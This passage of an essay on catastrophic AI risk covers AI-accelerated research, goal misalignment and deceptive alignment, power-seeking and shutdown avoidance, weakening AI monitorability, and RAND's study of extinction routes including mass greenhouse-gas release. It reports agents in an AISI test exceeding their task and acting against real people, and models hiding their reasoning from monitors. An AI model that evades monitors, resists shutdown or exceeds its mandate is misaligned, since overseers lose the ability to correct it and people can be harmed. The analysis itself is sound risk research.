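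The most common explanation of how it could happen is that AI will help to build better AI. Suppose one round of improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. The total grows in the same way as the number of infections from a self-spreading vaccine. If *r* is below 1, the total levels off. If *r* is 1 or more, it keeps growing until something runs out, such as chips, electricity or useful experiments.

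METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic measuring how much AI was already speeding up research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was making an extra 0.9 years' worth of progress each year, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of that, or about 0.7 years.

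These numbers are less certain than they look. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

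Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and saw no clear bottleneck. That may be right, but we can't determine *r* from one year at double speed. The speedup could be the start of an explosion or a single jump that levels off. The measurements will also get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported two weeks later that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

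Newport's doubts looked stronger in 2025 than they do now, because AI has kept improving and probably now does much of the work of improving itself. This supports the premise about ability, at least on the well-specified tasks that METR's figures cover, but it isn't evidence about what goals such a system would have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though it thought they might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

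### Goals that differ from ours

An AI acquires its goals through training rather than from code that developers write line by line. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended that behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored points by circling one spot and hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

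In the philosopher's version of this problem, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think this story ignores how people adopt technology. A robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. If it did, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control over anything important.

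That seems right for a system that can't hide its faults. The harder case is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in tests but would behave differently once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AI to help catch it.

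Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have much less faith in help from AI. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the book's website, argues that nobody has a good way to check whether a proposed solution works, so an AI would have to be both very capable and already trustworthy before we could rely on its answer.

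AI systems today often do something slightly different from what people ask. It is much less clear whether a very capable system would depart from people's wishes in a large and lasting way. Such a system would presumably understand what people want, so it would not make the crude mistake in the paperclip story. But it could understand people's wishes without acting on them, as a con artist does with his victims.

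### Reasons to gain power

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the next premise with a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computers and influence would also be useful for almost any goal.

A small calculation shows why this might be common. Suppose an agent that stays on can reach any of *n* outcomes, and shutdown leads to one other outcome. If its goal ranks all of these outcomes at random, the chance that shutdown comes top is:

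1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

If an agent can reach nine outcomes by staying on and only one by being switched off, the chance that a randomly chosen goal is best met by being switched off is one in ten. The chance falls to one in a hundred if staying on leaves 99 outcomes open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

But developers don't pick goals at random, and they train their systems to stop when asked. A narrow goal, such as translating a letter by noon, gives a system little reason to take over anything. Trying to seize power also risks getting caught, so an agent with modest aims may do better by cooperating. The premise is most convincing for AI with open-ended, long-term goals. Companies have a reason to move toward such AI, because customers will pay for agents that can run a project for weeks without supervision.

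Newport has also argued that we shouldn't talk about AI agents as if they had intentions. An agent is a text-predicting model plus a control program that people wrote, and he sees its odd behaviour as a sign that it is unpredictable, not that it has a will of its own. He is right that the control program is ordinary code that people can change. But a chess program can beat us without having a will of its own. An agent whose steps kept leading towards a harmful result, and kept getting around obstacles, would be dangerous whether or not we described it as having intentions.

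### Failure to correct the system

Operators can stop today's agents by closing an account or switching off a computer, if they notice something is wrong. Agents work too quickly for people to read everything they do, so developers often use a second AI to monitor them. The monitor reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and can block a harmful step.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also says of the underlying problem that "alignment is not solved". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the decline in monitorability was faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly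 solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

Even a good monitor will miss something eventually. If it catches 99% of harmful attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets past it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the attempts continue after the monitor catches one. If operators instead shut down every copy of the agent the first time it is caught, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then and causes the harm is about 1%. How people react to a warning therefore matters as much as how often the monitor works. A company with paying customers may be reluctant to shut down everything because of one alarm.

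AISI has itself had to respond to such a warning. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its security tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. By October it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The agents did things nobody intended and the safeguards didn't prevent it, but people found out, stopped the tests and changed them. So the evidence on oversight supports the premise about correction and, to some extent, the one about goals. It doesn't show that agents have lasting aims of their own or seek power.

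### What planning would change

An epidemic can miss an island, and nobody then redirects it there. An advanced AI that was planning the damage could notice that the island still had people on it and try something else. This would remove much of the protection that humanity gets from living far apart.

Suppose 1,000 isolated communities survived a disaster, and a hostile system found and destroyed a tenth of the remaining ones each year. The number left after *t* years would be about:

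1,000 × 0.9*ᵗ*

About 350 would be left after ten years, five after 50 and probably none after 100. If the system found only 1% of them each year, 366 would remain after a century. The survivors might also hide better, move, start new communities or attack the machines. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, planning mainly raises *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, but only if the planner outlasts the catastrophe and can still act in remote places.

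### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, published the most detailed attempt so far to work out how an AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could succeed, and not whether it would try. They examined three ways of doing it:

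| Method | What it would take | RAND's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Launching the world's arsenals | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Several engineered germs, then action against isolated survivors | Not shown to be likely, but possible |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Making a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

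The study considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give an AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. None of these routes would change what the explosions, fallout and soot can do, so the team expected humanity to survive in every case.

Vermeer and colleagues took pathogens more seriously. They thought someone could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. They saw isolated communities as the main obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's suggestion that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against populations a germ had missed. The germ then wouldn't have to be quite so deadly.

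The greenhouse-gas case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. One of them, sulphur hexafluoride, warms the planet about 24,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. By that measure, 300 million tonnes would equal about 7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 180 years of today's emissions. The comparison is inaccurate for such large amounts, but it shows the rough scale.

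Making that much gas in secret would be extremely difficult. The world now releases about 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year, so releasing 300 million tonnes at that rate would take more than 30,000 years. Making it would also require around 480 million tonnes of fluorspar, the main ore of fluorine, or roughly 50 years of the world's mining. Scientists have detected far smaller releases of other gases. In 2018 they reported, from air measurements alone, that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. An AI could avoid detection by air measurements if it stored the gas and released it all at once, but it would then have to hide the mines, factories and tanks.

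The study concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.
- It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

If any one of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer still considered it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. Instead he recommended AI-safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

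The most debatable requirement is that the AI must have extinction as its objective. Sailors and their animals wiped out the dodo without anyone planning it. An AI with some other goal might remove people because they could interfere, or take over the land and energy that people need. Vermeer's team is probably right that nobody, human or AI, could accidentally make hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas in secret. But an AI that already had control would not need secrecy.

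### Taking control first

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory mainly argued that an AI could gain control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI could likewise start with threats or propaganda, or hire helpers with stolen money. The Observatory also saw no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied.

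The reply is right that an AI could gain control without first being able to kill everyone. But the Dutch example is less helpful than it looks, because the bombs came with an invading army, and the occupation depended on soldiers and on local officials who kept working. The occupation ended after five years, when armies elsewhere defeated Germany. An AI would need a substitute for those soldiers and officials, and it would have to avoid defeat everywhere and permanently.

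RAND's examination of three known methods can't rule out others that nobody has thought of. But a critic who appeals to unknown methods hasn't shown that any exist, and the Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations can't settle it.

### AI's dependence on human infrastructure

AI needs electricity, cooling, working chips and people to replace broken parts, so an AI that killed those people would soon stop working. The RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, expect that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

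Large computer systems fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the interruptions. Software restarted the training nearly every time without much human help, but it couldn't make replacement chips, which requires mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world.

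An AI that needed people to run power stations, factories and mines could wait until robots could do this work. It could also keep people alive and pay, deceive or force them to do it. Dependence on infrastructure is therefore a strong argument against sudden extinction caused by anything like today's AI. It is a weaker argument against permanent disempowerment, in which people might keep running the power stations but have no real influence over decisions. The protection will also weaken if companies automate factories, mines and repair work, which they have ordinary commercial reasons to do.

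### Is AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between superintelligence and nuclear weapons, and conclude that superintelligence is a much harder problem. Several of the differences are in the technology. Nuclear weapons aren't smarter than people, don't copy or improve themselves, and don't make plans. Engineers can calculate a bomb's power before they build it, and making one in a laboratory doesn't give you thousands more a week later. A realistic nuclear war would leave survivors. The other differences are in how people behave. No venture-backed companies are increasing the number of warheads tenfold every year, experts agree that nuclear weapons kill, and governments work hard to avoid nuclear war.

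The most important difference between advanced AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI could plan, whereas a warhead can't choose its target. The people who could start a nuclear war have families and countries to lose, which gives them a reason to hold back. Deterrence might not work on an AI that had nothing comparable to lose. But nuclear weapons already exist, while an AI that posed this threat would have to satisfy all the premises of the loss-of-control argument. Today's agents plan, sometimes in ways their operators didn't want, but people still own them and can switch them off.

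Copying is a serious difference too, and we can estimate how fast it could happen. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each of its internal numbers per token, a short piece of text. Running the finished model takes about two. The computers that trained it can therefore run it on roughly three times as many tokens a day. If training covered 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 150 billion a day, the same computers could then process about 450 billion a day. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second gets through 4.3 million in a day, so there would be room for:

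450 billion ÷ 4.3 million ≈ 100,000 copies

In practice there might be several times fewer, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training. Still, a bomb can't be copied this way. AI also copies itself somewhat differently from a germ, which builds its offspring from the body it infects, while a copied model needs advanced chips that someone has already made. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could control them somewhat as they control enriched uranium.

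The effects of nuclear weapons are also easier to predict, though not as clearly as the list suggests. Physicists can calculate an explosion, but they missed nuclear winter for about four decades and still disagree about how much soot would rise.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity gets only one attempt with superintelligence, whereas engineers can learn from a nuclear accident. There would be no second attempt after a permanent loss of control, but people can study the smaller failures that come before it, as AISI did in 2026. The disagreement is about whether fixes for weaker systems would still work on much stronger ones, which nobody can test safely in advance.

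About 12,000 nuclear warheads exist today, and a few people could order the use of thousands of them within minutes. No current AI can do anything similar. Nuclear war is the more certain danger now, but it is less able to kill everyone. Superintelligence might be able to do so if the disputed premises are true.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the world, even if it greatly exceeds human ability in the laboratory. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't think its effects will be small. Factories that bought electric motors gained little from them for a long time, until owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and courts have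 been even slower to adopt complicated models, because mistakes there can do serious harm. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that even self-improving AI would follow this pattern.

Slow adoption would reduce the risk of losing control of AI because people could discover faults while the stakes were low. Narayanan and Kapoor also list many ways to limit a system that don't depend on trusting it. Operators can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs and monitor it with simpler software. Stronger computer security and better protection of laboratories would work against a misbehaving AI as well as a human attacker.

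The AI Futures Project replies that the most cautious users don't determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors didn't wait for hospitals to approve an official tool, and in one survey 76% of them were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The project is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know the technology well, face few rules about using it themselves and can use a new model immediately. *AI is not normal technology* adds that gradual effects at first wouldn't prove that AI is like earlier technologies.

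METR's findings fit this reply, because Anthropic was using its own models for research. They are much weaker evidence about the world outside the company. A company can double the speed of its research without any hospital, power station or army changing how it works, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about everything outside the laboratory even if they are wrong about what happens inside it. There would still be a danger if a system inside the company became powerful enough to escape the company's control.

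The two sides partly agree about the controls. The AI Futures Project considers them valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. It compares this to computer security, where a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations ruled that out. The AI Futures Project responds by pointing to the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people dismissed warnings of a pandemic because they still depended on unproven assumptions. Astronomers could safely settle the asteroid question years before any impact, but we might be able to settle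 the question about AI only after someone had built the dangerous system.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that drastic restrictions on AI would do harm by concentrating it in a few hands. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the two positions as worldviews that each seem obviously true to those who hold them. But their case has a large gap, because they leave out military AI on the grounds that much of it is secret and it works under different pressures. Armies control the weapons, and they may be less willing than hospitals to wait for proof of safety if they think an enemy won't wait.

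## How many people could set off a disaster, and whether defence can keep up

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a few leaders control them. If anyone could build the same bombs at home, the world would be far more dangerous, even though each explosion would be no larger. The risk from a technology depends on how much damage it can do, how many people can use it, and how well everyone else can protect themselves.

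### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck, and that we cannot undo an invention once we have made it.

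Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the more optimistic version, people abandon many cities and the police execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In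 the other, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world with three features:

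- Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- Nobody can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is 1.2 billion people, which would leave about 7 billion alive, so a black ball that devastating need not threaten extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

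| Type | Why the world is vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the planet into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | Powerful states have a reason to use very destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight harm | Much worse global warming |

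Physicists consider the strange-matter accident extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that physicists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

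The ability to strike first without facing retaliation would be dangerous even if only two countries had nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, neither superpower could count on finding the other's missile submarines, so each expected retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack first.

In the global-warming case, a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. Bostrom suggests that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population into a harmful practice. CFCs were a mild example, since each buyer got a better refrigerator and did very little damage alone.

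If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the danger would depend on both how easy they were to make and how much they could destroy. One person with a bomb that could destroy a city could not end civilisation, but hundreds of such people might. If a germ could kill billions after a single release, one group would be enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years once such a germ could be made, even if making it took five semi-skilled people a year.

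### The arithmetic of access

Suppose *N* people or organisations could each cause a disaster, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

| Who has access | Chance for each, per year | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | In ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
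| 9 states | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 laboratories | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 individuals | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the example, each state is a thousand times more likely to cause a disaster than each individual, but there are so many individuals that a disaster is close to certain within ten years.

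The assumption of independence ignores how actors influence each other. States react to each other, so one nuclear attack makes another much more likely. In the extreme case, where either all nine attack or none does, the chance of a disaster falls to 0.1% a year, but the disaster is a world war. Individuals may copy each other too. Bostrom expects that the first attack with an easy weapon would give the idea to many people who had never thought of it. But governments would also tighten security, which would lower *p*.

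Our estimate of *p* may also be wrong for everyone at once. Suppose the weapon may not work, so all million individuals have either a 2 in 1,000,000 chance each of causing a disaster in a given year or no chance at all. If both cases are equally likely, the average is still 1 in 1,000,000, but the chance of a disaster in the first year is 43% instead of 63%, and the chance that one ever happens is at most 50%.

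Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder and could not be deterred. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". One in a million is 8,200 people worldwide. It might seem that halving their number would halve the danger, but Bostrom puts the reduction at only 5% or 10%. Halving the number saves civilisation only if the number of attackers needed happens to lie between 4,100 and 8,200. We have little idea how destructive a future weapon would be, so the number needed could be one or several thousand. If it could equally well lie anywhere in a range that spans four factors of ten, the chance that halving makes the difference is:

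log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 8%

Keeping the weapon out of most people's hands would therefore help more than reducing the number who want to use it.

### What is hard to get

Very few people could build a nuclear weapon today, mainly because they couldn't get the plutonium or enriched uranium. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a method of making a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. As Nielsen recounts, McPhee published the remark in 1974, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built a bomb from these designs, because countries with nuclear technology keep fairly good control of both materials. Producing either one takes large, expensive plants.

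Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers because the method could make enrichment plants smaller and harder to find. Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that companies making fuel for power stations would obey a ban while North Korea and Iran ignored it. That is a real drawback, but a ban could still help if the companies would otherwise have made the method cheap and widely known.

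Biological weapons don't have a bottleneck like uranium. Germs can multiply, so an attacker would not need a large stockpile. Ordinary medical research also uses much of the equipment an attacker would need. The main obstacles are skill and access to good laboratories. Bostrom therefore suggests background checks on staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

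According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes a historian's statement that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, so having enough poison to kill millions evidently doesn't give a group the skill to deliver it. But the cult also had money, scientists and a wish to bring about the apocalypse, so we can't count on people with that wish always being incompetent loners.

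With AI, the scarce things are computing power and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Computing power is a strong barrier at the frontier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. But better methods have also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If a model costs $100 million to train now, and that trend continues, training an equally good one in five years would cost:

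$100 million ÷ 3⁵ ≈ $410,000

That assumes no fall in the price of chips. The biggest companies would have much better models by then, which might help them defend others. But if the $100 million model could help someone make a weapon, the cheap one could too.

Model weights are a weaker barrier because they are just a file. Someone who steals or downloads them can use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

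| Technology | Hardest thing to get | What could make it easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Smaller, cheaper enrichment plants |
| Engineered germs | Skill and laboratory access | Automated equipment and expert advice from AI |
| Advanced AI | Computing power, or a copy of the weights | More efficient training, theft or open release |

The need for uranium has been the most durable of these barriers because governments can count and guard a physical material. Skill is harder to guard because scientists publish their methods and teach students.

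### When more effort helps the defender

Even a weapon that everybody had would do little harm if everybody were protected from it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their clearest example is software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws that attackers could exploit, and that an attacker and a defender each find *x* of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, and their expected number is:

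*x* × (*N* − *x*) ÷ *N*

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once the defender finds more than half of the flaws, each improvement leaves the attacker fewer flaws to exploit. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so better tools start to help the defender before that point. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

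The same pattern applies to walls and armies. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, which did not cover the Belgian frontier. A line twice as long might have been much more than twice as useful.

Defence can win in the end only if defenders can fully protect any single point and can also cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each side fires the same number, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile. On average, one missile in an attack of 10 gets through, and 100 in an attack of 1,000. Firing far more interceptors would help, but eventually they would get in each other's way. Small drones can hover and coordinate, so a large enough defensive swarm might eventually block every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

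They leave attacks with germs to later research. Attackers seem to have the advantage there, because a germ needs to get through only once before it spreads by itself, while a new vaccine has to reach people all over the world. But defence doesn't have to stop every infection. If each case would normally infect three others, blocking just over two-thirds of infections would make the outbreak shrink. Good ventilation and masks also work against many germs, including ones that nobody has identified.

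Fire is an encouraging precedent for defence. Almost anyone can light a fire cheaply, and a single fire can destroy a city. Safety matches are harder to light by accident, but they don't stop arsonists. Nielsen points out that society protects the buildings instead. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year, or nearly $1,000 per person, on fire safety, including safer materials, meeting building codes, and detecting and responding to fires. People dislike the rules and the expense but accept them because they have seen the damage fires cause.

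Nielsen thinks we might one day protect buildings from germs in a similar way. He notes that high-security laboratory space costs very roughly $1,000 a square foot, about the same as property in San Francisco. Giving every American 100 square feet of it would cost around $34 trillion, or about what the US economy produces in a year. He isn't proposing this, and cleaner air in ordinary buildings would be far cheaper. A rich country could afford a lot of protection if it had decades to build it. Poor countries could not, and outbreaks can spread to other continents, which city fires don't usually do.

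Nielsen also uses the comparison to criticise safeguards inside AI models. The Arc Institute excluded all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data for Evo 2, its biological AI model. As a result, the model is very bad at designing human viruses. But its developers released it openly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily undo the precaution with further training. Kevin Esvelt's group needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open language model so that it gave much more help with dangerous biology.

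Nielsen goes a bit too far when he concludes that a safe and powerful AI model is as unstable an idea as a match that can't start fires. Nearly everyone can buy matches, but only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and safeguards on those models can delay misuse while others build defences. His argument is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

### AI and the speed of other technologies

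AI could make other technologies more dangerous even if people never lose control of it. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out the argument that some technologies would endanger humanity if developed, and that AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them.

AI advice could greatly increase the number of people with both the motive and the ability to make a weapon. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the skill to make a certain weapon, and skill is unrelated to motive. Of the 8,200 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million group, the expected number with the skill is 0.08, so probably nobody has both. If AI advice allowed one person in 100 to make the weapon, the expected number would be 82.

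AI could also replace the helpers a plot would need. Most people would refuse to join a plan for mass murder, and many would report it. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 64%. For a plot of two people, it is about 10%. AI Impacts notes that this kind of argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The same limit applies to this example, because the 5% figure is made up.

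The speed of technological change is a separate problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the actual decision.

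MacAskill and Moorhouse list new germs, far larger nuclear arsenals and armies of tiny drones among the weapons that might come out of such a decade. They calculate that one lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Getting each drone to its target would be much harder than storing them, but the calculation shows how little material such a weapon might need.

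AI can speed up defence too, especially in software, where it can find a flaw, write the repair and send it to millions of computers within days. It helps less in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and better tracking of new diseases. AI can help with the research behind all of these, but someone still has to manufacture the masks and install the lamps. Even a faultless vaccine design has to go through trials and approval. When US regulators considered the first COVID-19 vaccines, they had to give 15 days' notice before their advisers could meet.

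Nielsen thinks the best sceptical argument is that society has always dealt with problems as they appeared. For every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, thousands of inventions had early faults that people fixed. He accepts that this will keep working in the short term. But the argument assumes that dangers grow slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and even experts can fail to foresee them. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

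### Would faster progress be safer?

Tabarrok argues that we should invent faster, because most dangerous inventions probably have an antidote and speed would shorten the wait for it. Cheap vaccines, for example, could make an engineered germ much less dangerous without police having to watch every laboratory.

Suppose a dangerous invention arrives 20 years before the defence against it, and the risk of disaster is 1% a year until people are protected. If research goes ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to two years. But the defence protects nobody until people put it in place, which might take another ten years however fast research goes.

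| Speed of research | Chance of disaster if the antidote works at once | If it takes ten years to install |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 18% | 26% |
| Twice as fast | 10% | 18% |
| Ten times as fast | 2% | 11% |

Faster research still helps here, which supports Tabarrok, but it would also bring the next danger sooner. If dangerous inventions had been arriving once a decade, the world would normally be working on about three defences at a time. With research ten times as fast, it would have to work on about twelve. If the extra work lengthened installation from ten years to 28, the risk from each danger would return to 26%. So faster progress is safer only if governments and factories can keep up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they can.

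It would be better to develop protective technologies faster and dangerous ones more slowly, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Tabarrok accepts that people can often judge a technology's immediate effects, but argues that its later effects quickly become very uncertain. If a nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would have been a black ball, and nobody would have predicted that when physicists developed it. This uncertainty is a good reason not to restrict basic science, but people can still act on dangers they already see, such as mirror bacteria. To search for dangers systematically, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* a map of possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that researchers could identify the black balls and avoid developing them.

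### Is the danger from small groups growing?

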